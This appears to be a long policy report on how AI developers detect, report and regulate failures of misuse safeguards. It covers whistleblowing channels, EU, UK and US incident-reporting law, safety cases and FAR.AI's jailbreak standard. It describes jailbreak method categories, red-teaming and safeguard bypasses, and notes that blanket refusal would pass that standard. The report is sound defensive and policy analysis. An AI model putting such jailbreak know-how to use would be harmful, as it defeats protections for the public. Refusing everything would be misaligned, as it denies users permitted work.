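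The Next Web reports that Anthropic used one of its own models to check a draft of its August Risk Report. The company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but did not rewrite the section before publishing the report. An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than a person could in the same time, but this one is the company's own product, and the company decides what to do about its findings.

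Other teams also need to hear about the fault, because they may have copied the faulty settings. Google has a central tool where employees can look up current incidents and find the people working on them. A safety team should be more careful about what it announces, since telling employees that one route has no biology classifier would also help a malicious insider. The safety team can ask every team to run the test requests immediately and explain why after the repair.

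### What AI companies have published

Outsiders know little about how closely AI companies follow such a procedure. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for frameworks that companies use to report serious incidents and found none for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The following month, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes its response to safety incidents.

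OpenAI told the institute that it has formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, but it did not say what the thresholds were. It can also restore an earlier model worldwide or restrict a model's capabilities, such as tool use, and it cited the GPT-4o rollback as an example.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answers. It said it could restore a previous model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported at least one full emergency drill, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week. These survey answers show what the company says it has prepared, not how well it would respond. The drill is still a good sign, because drills can reveal problems such as a missing password or an absent manager before a real emergency.

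All of these answers describe what happens after the company recognises an emergency. They give much less detail about the earlier stage, when a product engineer has noticed something odd and has to persuade someone else that it matters.

### Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance

Anthropic has published more than most AI companies about one type of internal report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires a process for staff to report possible violations of the policy. A broken spam filter probably would not qualify, but a missing biology classifier could, because Anthropic promises in the RSP to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports, or to track and report the differences.

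Staff can report under their own names or anonymously. They can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. This choice matters because the officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, so an employee may want to report a problem with a launch that the officer approved. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member, though the RSP does not require that member to be independent of management.

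Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, though the RSP sets no deadline, and to correct substantiated problems and document what it finds. The Board receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss one without the Board knowing. Anthropic must promptly tell the Board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

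Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation when they make a report. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer checks only procedure, so they could confirm that Anthropic investigated a report without judging whether its conclusion was right.

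Anthropic first published its detailed reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by a group that campaigns for such disclosures, welcomed the step but noted that the policy did not cover other misconduct or violations of law. Anthropic handled those under unpublished policies. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to Anthropic's president. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route should help an engineer who has found a missing classifier but doesn't know whether that violates the policy.

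It is less clear whether contractors can use the process. Anthropic wrote the December version for employees and Board members. AIWI thought it also covered some research partners but could not determine how far it extended to the wider workforce. This uncertainty is serious because the 50,000 contractors whose requests went unblocked were best placed to notice the classifier gap. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the law should require anonymous internal channels for contractors as well as employees.

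### The case of Shane Jones

Microsoft and one of its employees, Shane Jones, disagreed about his report of a safeguard failure. Jones was a principal software engineering lead who worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers. In his own testing, he found that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could produce violent and sexual pictures that its safeguards should have stopped. Microsoft had based the tool on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model.

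Some of the pictures did not require a jailbreak. In a letter quoted in ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, Jones said that the prompt "car accident" tended to produce images with inappropriate sexual content. The evidence was useful because anyone could try the same prompt. The broadcaster CNBC later produced images similar to his, according to Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes*.

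Jones reported his findings inside Microsoft in December 2023 and urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that Microsoft refused. In January, Jones described his concerns on LinkedIn, but he removed the post after Microsoft's legal team asked him to. He also wrote to US senators that month and met Senate staff in February.

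On March 6, 2024, Jones sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool and add disclosures to the product, and that he alleged the company's lawyers had stopped him from warning the public.

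Microsoft responded that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems, according to The Durango Herald. Jones had already spent three months trying to get the problems fixed. IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024) reports that he went public because of a lack of internal response.

It is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft handled the report badly. A company can reasonably decide to repair a product without withdrawing it, and Jones's account of the internal discussions is only one side. But if Microsoft was working on repairs, it evidently failed to convince Jones, who had reported the faults. Microsoft might have kept the dispute inside the company by giving him a written decision with reasons, a date for the repairs and someone to appeal to.

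Some conditions have changed since this case. At the time, none of the six AI companies that AIWI follows, which do not include Microsoft, had published a policy on internal whistleblowing. OpenAI published one in October 2024 and Anthropic in December 2025, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had still not published theirs in full. California has also passed SB 53, a law that includes whistleblower protections and that Anthropic supported. But it mainly addresses catastrophic risks, so it might not have helped someone worried about violent and sexual images.

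### Why reports fail

A company may not act on a report if a launch is close. Delaying the launch hurts the business immediately and visibly, while a weak safeguard may never lead to harm. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI's managers faced a similar choice when they launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. An engineer who reports a missing classifier is more likely to stop a launch if the company has already agreed that a missing classifier is enough to stop one, because she then has to prove only that it is missing. Otherwise she has to convince people who have promised customers a date that the launch might cause enough harm to justify a delay.

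When it is unclear who owns a safeguard, a fault can go unreported even if everyone agrees it is serious. Anthropic's training-data filters failed for so long partly because teams had conflicting assumptions about who was responsible for what, which can lead each team to believe that another is handling the problem. Jones faced a similar difficulty because he did not work on the image generator, and its underlying model came from another company. An inventory that names a person responsible for each safeguard helps, as long as someone updates the names when people change jobs.

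Weak evidence is easy to dismiss. A report that "the model feels less safe" gives the recipient nothing to reproduce, and a single bad answer may be an ordinary miss by a working classifier. The engineer in the invented case had three different requests and a log without verdicts, both of which another engineer could check in minutes. But a company that accepted only precise reports would lose valuable warnings. The GPT-4o testers were right that something was wrong, although they couldn't say what. It makes sense to assign someone to investigate a vague report, because the person who noticed the problem may not have access to the logs that would explain it.

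Fear of retaliation stops some people from reporting. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had reported internally first, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The 95% figure is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it seems, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. A worried employee would want to know what share of internal reporters suffer retaliation, which this figure doesn't measure.

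Anonymous channels reduce the fear of reporting but cannot remove it. If only four engineers can see the logs for a new feature, a report that quotes those logs must come from one of them. Leaving out the details would protect the reporter better but make the report vague. Employees can avoid this problem if reporting faults is a routine part of their job and scheduled tests produce the evidence automatically, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague.

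When a failure becomes public, outsiders often cannot tell whether nobody noticed it or somebody reported it and got no answer. Casar's letter said Anthropic had not fully answered questions including whether anyone, inside or outside the company, had warned it before its models got into other organisations' systems.

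## What does the law require when a safeguard changes or fails?

The law partly determines whether anyone outside a company learns that a safeguard has failed. Britain and the European Union require some companies to reassess risk when they change a service. The EU and California also require AI developers to report certain incidents to the government, and New York will do so from January 2027. A company can have one duty without the other. For example, it may have to assess a risky feature that never harms anyone, or have nothing to report when a safeguard fails by accident.

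### Reassessing risk when a service changes

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers services on which people can come across other users' content, such as social networks. Section 9 requires these services to keep an up-to-date assessment of the risk from illegal content. Before they make "any significant change" to their design or operation, they must assess the effects of that change. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* that a change is significant if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. Withdrawing a safeguard may qualify, so a social network could need a new assessment before dropping a filter.

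Ofcom also expects providers to review their assessments every year and name someone responsible. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that 69 of the 104 assessments Ofcom examined did not name anyone responsible. Ofcom plans to check whether providers assess the risks before they add generative AI functions.

A risk assessment can go out of date even if the product stays the same. In December 2025, the British government made cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences, and Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) revised the guidance to reflect this. Wiggin's *Risk Assessments* notes that providers must update their assessments whenever Ofcom significantly changes its own assessment of the risks.

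The Act is less useful for accidents. The duty to carry out a new assessment applies to a "proposed change", so a classifier failure caused by a wrong setting would fall only under the general duty to keep the assessment up to date. The Act also leaves out some chatbots. Ofcom guidance from December 2025, as summarised by Digital Policy Alert, applies the Act to chatbots on user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time, and offers neither search nor pornography, can fall outside the Act.

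The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks at least once a year and before they launch functions likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The Act does not define "critical". The word suggests a higher threshold than Britain's "significant", but a platform that treats a new feature as minor risks the European Commission disagreeing.

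The more detailed rules for AI developers are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers the most advanced models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose whether to sign the Code. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act.

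A company that signs must keep two documents current: a Framework, which describes how it manages severe risks in general, and a Model Report, which explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable. It must reassess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective. It must update the Model Report if something materially undermines the explanation, such as new tools for the model, a new use or a near miss. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

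These rules handle accidents better than the British Act does, because a weakened safeguard can require a review even if nobody meant to weaken it. The Code also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so a risk assessment that left out contractors' unfiltered access, as Anthropic's did in February 2026, would probably be incomplete. But the company decides whether its own explanation has been materially undermined, and it may be slow to conclude that it has.

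### How regulators responded to Grok

After X let people use Grok to edit other users' photographs, British and EU regulators began investigating whether it had followed their rules on new features. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, 2026, partly into whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly over whether X had assessed Grok's functions before deploying them and had sent the Commission a report.

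Opening a case does not establish that a company broke the law. A duty to assess risk is easier to enforce than a duty to make a product safe, because the regulator can ask for a dated assessment. If X had none, Ofcom would not need to prove that one would have prevented the images. The weakness is that neither law requires the regulator to approve a feature before launch, so both regulators acted after the images had spread.

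Ofcom's powers also depended on whether someone used Grok on X or in the separate Grok app. In February, Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images in the app. X had a duty to assess the risk and the app's provider apparently did not, even though the same model could make the same picture in either place.

Other governments used different powers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. This was much faster than an investigation, but it also cut off people using Grok harmlessly. California's attorney general opened an investigation and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images.

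Ofcom has since extended its enforcement to other services. A programme that began on September 9, 2026 focuses on adult and messaging services, according to Reed Smith's running list of enforcement actions, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Several of these services have started using StopNCII, which recognises copies of intimate images that victims have reported. StopNCII would not prevent a tool like Grok from making a new image, because there would be no earlier copy to match.

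### Which incidents must a company report?

Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, the provider of an advanced general-purpose model should report "without undue delay" any serious incident that the model's development or use causes. The Code adds specific deadlines. In the United States, the main laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

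| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but the Commission has had enforcement powers over the underlying law since August 2, 2026 | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
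| California's SB 53 | In force | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | The company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

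New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can also start earlier. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. The EU Code also covers suspected involvement in an incident if the company thinks it reasonably likely.

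The Code also requires more information than California does. The company has to describe the chain of events and explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so officials there might not learn which safeguard failed.

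The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some AI used in hiring and medicine. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives a general reporting deadline of 15 days, or two days for some urgent cases. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on this duty count a malfunction as a cause of harm, even an indirect one, if the harm would probably not have occurred without it.

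### A classifier that was off for months

Suppose a large developer discovers that its biological weapons classifier has been off at one entry point for six months. The company turns it back on, searches the stored conversations and finds no sign of harm. It has signed the EU Code and does business in California and New York.

California's SB 53 would not require an incident report for a disabled classifier, because that is not one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident: interference with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. The law's 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents.

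The company might still have broken the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company promised in its framework to run the classifier on all traffic, it broke that promise for six months, but the law doesn't require it to report the violation. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover what the company wrote before it found the fault, but the company could not safely repeat the same claims afterwards.

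The law is unclear when a gap affects contractors, as Anthropic's did. Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. The law does not define internal use, but it excludes from "deployment" any access that a company gives third parties mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Contractors who produce training data therefore arguably count as internal users, so an assessment of the gap might belong in the next summary.

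New York would require nothing if the company found the gap in December 2026, because the RAISE Act would not yet be in force. It would still require nothing from January, because the Act defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. An earlier version would probably have covered the gap, since it included the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the failure had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. Six months without a weapons classifier arguably would suggest that. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that removed the wording, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

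The EU Code would not require a serious-incident report either, because there was no harm and no cybersecurity breach. The gap would count as a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. The EU's AI Office would probably still learn of it, because the European Commission gives a near miss as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, with a note explaining the change.

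The company could also argue that it had no need to update its Model Report because the model's trained refusals had kept the risk acceptable throughout. This would be hard to defend if the original report had relied on the classifier. Even a cooperative company has no fixed deadline for approving the update, only a "reasonable amount of time", so the AI Office could learn of the gap much later than it would learn of a serious incident.

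All these answers could change if the search of the conversations found a victim. Under the Code, the company would have 10 days to report a death once it suspected that the model was reasonably likely to have contributed. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is much higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. If someone used the model's advice to poison one person, the company might have to report it in the EU but not in California.

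### Protection for employees who report

The law may protect an employee who reports the gap even if the company has no duty to report it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. If the company's published framework promised a working classifier, not having one could be a violation.

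The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. It does not cover going to a newspaper. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a difficult standard to meet, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

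The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a missing classifier may not be covered, and a contractor at a data-labelling firm almost certainly isn't. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

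New York's original RAISE Act prohibited retaliation, but lawmakers dropped that provision from the amended version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

EU law covers more people, because the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers as well as employees. The AI Act extends the directive to violations of its own rules. The Code also lists several examples of a healthy safety culture, one of which is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks and reasonably believes it to be true. Because this is only an example, it is weaker than a ban on retaliation.

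### Should companies have to report near misses?

Supporters of near-miss reporting can point to aviation, where NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for American pilots and other aviation workers to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Investigators can learn from thousands of close calls without waiting for a crash.

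AI developers have even more reason to learn this way, because the worst outcomes are rare and may be hard to trace. Someone who got advice from an unfiltered model might not use it for a year, and by then the company might have deleted the conversation. The Code notes that information about the causes of an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone knows the incident happened, so it makes companies keep records in advance. Near-miss reporting would also give some of that information to other developers, who could check their own systems for the same fault.

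California's legislators wrote that incident reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A weapons classifier that has been off for months is such a risk, but their definition of an incident does not cover it.

The reporting burden is a serious objection if the definition of a near miss is too broad. In the invented example at the beginning, a working classifier let through 69 harmful requests a week. If each counted as a near miss, one product would generate about 3,600 reports a year, and officials would struggle to find the important ones. A narrower rule could require a report only when a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, which the company has publicly promised, is missing for more than a day. Most companies would then rarely have anything to report.

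Anthropic's June 2026 proposals take a small step in this direction by requiring companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. Companies would still not have to report a disabled classifier. The proposals would also require a new system card when a company releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one, but this would not cover safeguards that fail by accident after release.

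California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislators said that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The public will get only anonymised summaries. California lists its first summary as due on January 1, 2027, and New York's will begin a year later. A summary that mentions "one failure of a control" would protect the company, but other developers would not learn from it what to look for. Regulators could instead send developers a confidential technical description, though each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

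The risk that a report will tip off attackers depends on how long the repair takes. A company can often restore a missing classifier within hours of noticing the problem, so a report sent three days later would describe a weakness already fixed. If a jailbreak takes weeks to fix, however, a full report would give a working attack to a thief or a dishonest official. An early notice could leave out the attack method and give only the type of safeguard, the dates and the number of people with access.

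Every deadline in these laws depends on what the company knows, so a developer that rarely checks its safeguards will have few failures to report and will look better than a careful one. Fear of the consequences could also discourage checking and reporting, especially since a single jailbreak report led to export controls on Fable 5. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it has no equivalent of the aviation system's waiver of penalties. In California, a company that voluntarily disclosed its classifier gap could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The company could also protect itself next time by making vaguer promises in its framework, which would leave outsiders knowing less than before.

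New York may be able to require more reporting without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state office that oversees it consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. Those requirements might cover near misses, but a company could object that legislators deliberately removed failed controls from the Act, and the text does not settle whether that objection would be right.

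## Which parts of a safety process should be fixed, and which should change?

When a company claims that a model is acceptably safe, it relies on assumptions about attackers, the model and the software around it. The company needs to reassess the claim as soon as one of these assumptions fails. For instance, Anthropic raised its February 2026 rating of biological risk after learning that contractors' requests had bypassed its classifiers.

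But a company that can revise its rules for good reasons can also loosen them to launch a product. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, after four in the previous 29 months. Some of the changes made the policy stricter, and critics saw others as a retreat.

### Dynamic safety cases

A company may write an ordinary safety case before a release and not read it again until the next model. In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, in which monitored indicators trigger a review. For misuse safeguards, a company could choose a measurement that would change if an assumption became false, and decide in advance which results would require re-examining the claim. The table gives an invented example for each of the three kinds of assumption.

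| Assumption | Indicator | A review begins if |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need weeks to find a universal jailbreak | Hours that red-teamers need | A tester finds one within 20 hours |
| The updated model refuses what the old one refused | Refusals on stored harmful requests | The rate falls by more than two percentage points |
| Every request passes through the classifier | Requests answered, compared with requests examined | Nobody can explain a difference within a day |

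Setting these limits early helps because the people who would otherwise decide whether to hold a review may be busy or close to a launch. But an indicator can cover only an assumption that someone has written down. Anthropic's risk assessment had left out the human-feedback platforms, so nobody had a reason to choose an indicator for them. A company therefore also needs regular reviews that look for missing assumptions, whatever the indicators show.

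### From attackers' effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its AI assistant, with safeguards, keeps added expected harm within a set limit. It assumes the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Experts write the harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each period of work. The developer measures account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The red-teamers keep their accounts during the test, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to bans.

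The next step is to turn effort into risk. In slightly simplified notation, the expected harm in a year is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates this with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the product adds.

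Safeguards affect p(t) in the formula because they make the same progress take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards, and 90 if getting past them adds 60 days. Suppose also that there are ten attempts a year, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of success with all 60 answers and no chance otherwise. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 0.04 a year to 0.005, or from one in 25 years to one in 200.

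A universal jailbreak removes the extra 60 days. The risk then rises gradually, because even an attacker with unrestricted answers needs a month to finish. Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times, with every safeguard suddenly failing on a chosen date. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. The developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness within one month or restrict access to the assistant, so it would act in time.

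Both periods come from illustrative settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. The comparison between the periods is what matters. A month would be far too slow if an attacker could do serious harm within days, and the paper leaves that kind of threat as an open problem. The comparison also depends on the developer keeping its promise. Anthropic has not published its repair times, so outsiders can't tell whether it would meet a one-month limit.

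The estimates are uncertain because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model. Pessimistic numbers make the developer less likely to underestimate the risk, but too much pessimism produces false warnings and unnecessary restrictions. The calculation also assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker must invest. An assistant might also persuade someone to try who would never have started alone.

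The developer must also claim that the safeguards will stay in place, and the example's evidence for this now looks weak. It consists of the developer's own commitments and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. In May 2025, the month the paper appeared, Anthropic released models whose biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic, although no outsider had removed them. A real safety case would need continuous evidence that the safeguards are still in place, such as the comparison of answered and examined requests in the table above.

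### An invented example of exposure

A company can track its response time with a much simpler calculation:

exposure = serious jailbreaks a year × average days each stays open

The count of days should start when an attacker could first use the jailbreak, even if the company learns of it much later. Suppose attackers find six serious jailbreaks a year.

| Invented situation | Days before the company finds each one | Days to repair it | Exposure in jailbreak-days a year |
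|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 10 | 180 |
| With faster repair | 20 | 2 | 132 |
| With faster repair and faster detection | 5 | 2 | 42 |

Making repairs five times as fast reduces exposure by only about a quarter, because the jailbreaks go undetected for most of the time they work. A company in this position should assign its next engineers to detection.

Jailbreaks can overlap, so 180 jailbreak-days can cover fewer than 180 calendar days. If jailbreaks appear independently and at a steady rate, at least one is open about 39% of the time before the improvements and 11% after both. Anthropic's 2025 safety case allowed for a highly effective public jailbreak on one day in every five to ten, or 10% to 20% of days. The invented company would start far above that range and end near the bottom of it.

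The calculation leaves out a lot. It gives the same weight to a jailbreak that one researcher keeps secret as to one that thousands of people are sharing. It also counts one 30-day opening the same as ten three-day openings, although an attacker who needs a month of answers would find the single long opening much more useful. A repair can't remove answers attackers already have, and a rushed repair may block harmless work, which the calculation doesn't count.

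The most serious fault of a published jailbreak count is that it includes only the jailbreaks the company discovers, so a company that stopped looking would report fewer. The count therefore means little unless the company also reports how hard it searched, for example in hours of red teaming.

### The case against revisable rules

When Anthropic revised its RSP, it kept a firm minimum of protections against misuse but gave up a broader promise about training. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised not to train any model until it had good enough safeguards for it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists several protections that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do. For models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, these include classifiers, access controls and security controls.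 The Next Web's description of the new policy as a commitment only to match competitors' safety efforts is therefore too broad.

Anthropic said it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years of using it, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The case for revising the policy is reasonable, since a company can't foresee in 2023 which measures will matter in 2026, and an outdated rule can take staff away from more useful safety work. People who think a rule is pointless may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

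Changes to the thresholds are harder to defend, since the thresholds determine when stricter requirements apply. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects that the new biological threshold covers only models that could replace scarce human experts. He agrees that this is the main scenario but worries that a model might make such weapons easier to develop in some other way. He accepts a similar change to the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, though he finds it harder to understand.

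Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks after the May revision. The timing shows why outsiders are suspicious when a company changes a test it has to pass, although it doesn't show that the launch prompted the change. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company made a clarification in good faith or because it was convenient.

Mowshowitz expects any leading AI company to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the company to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically stays below the threshold. He would rather companies honour their thresholds even when they think a result shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss it.

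He thinks companies change their rules too easily, especially when a pending decision depends on the result. He still wants them to be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would have to avoid strict rules from the start. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made seemingly good decisions about which models to release, so his criticism is more about the reliability of the rules than the results.

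A dispute over the research threshold shows how a company can confuse its judgment of danger with its reading of a rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. If a company waits for signs of danger before it accepts that a model has crossed the threshold, it loses the time the warning was supposed to provide.

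### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

One solution is a minimum standard that the company cannot revise. In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, along with its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues define the standard by the attacks a model should withstand.

| Item | What Version 1.0 covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and cyberattacks | Fraud and other kinds of misuse |
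| Methods | 23 ways to frame a harmful request, 21 additions such as invented personas, 17 ways to disguise text or turn it into other media, and 6 follow-up messages | Any method not on the list |
| Combinations | Several methods in one attack | More than one disguise at a time |
| Attacker's behaviour | Prepared messages | Attacks that adjust to the model's replies |
| Failure | A known or easily discovered attack reliably gets usable help; in FAR.AI's tests, on more than 75% of the requests in a field | Jailbreaks that work less often |
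| Safeguards | Reasonable, state-of-the-art measures, which the developer can choose | A required design |

FAR.AI also recommends that developers monitor the model's reasoning, monitor its internal signals, use independent filters on prompts and replies, strengthen the order of priority among instructions, and test combinations of jailbreaks. A developer could ignore some of this advice and still meet the standard in other ways.

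The standard's main strength is that it requires only protection that other developers already provide, so a company that fails can't plausibly argue that the task is impossible. Passing is much weaker evidence about a company's safeguards than failing, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of biological requests would not count as universal in FAR.AI's tests, but it would be very useful to an attacker. The pass mark is also based only on harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would do well.

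The test conditions matter too. FAR.AI tested models in ordinary chat, without letting them act as agents, and ran most of them at high reasoning settings. Timm and colleagues believe more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If a government adopted the standard, it would have to specify the settings or require developers to pass at the weakest setting customers can choose. Otherwise, a model could pass at one setting and attackers could use a weaker one.

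Developers can also train against a published list of attacks, which might improve their results on the list without making their systems much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to revise even this minimum standard as attacks, safeguards and models change. The important difference from the RSP is that FAR.AI, which makes the revisions, has no model waiting for approval.

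The standard does not settle how much protection a more capable model needs, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says the field has not agreed on this. Protection that is adequate for a model with a student's knowledge of biology could be dangerously weak for one that can do an expert's work.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models and fields to test more closely. The second use suits it better, because if officials treated a pass as proof of safety, companies would have a reason to do only the minimum needed to pass.

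### The November 2026 release pause

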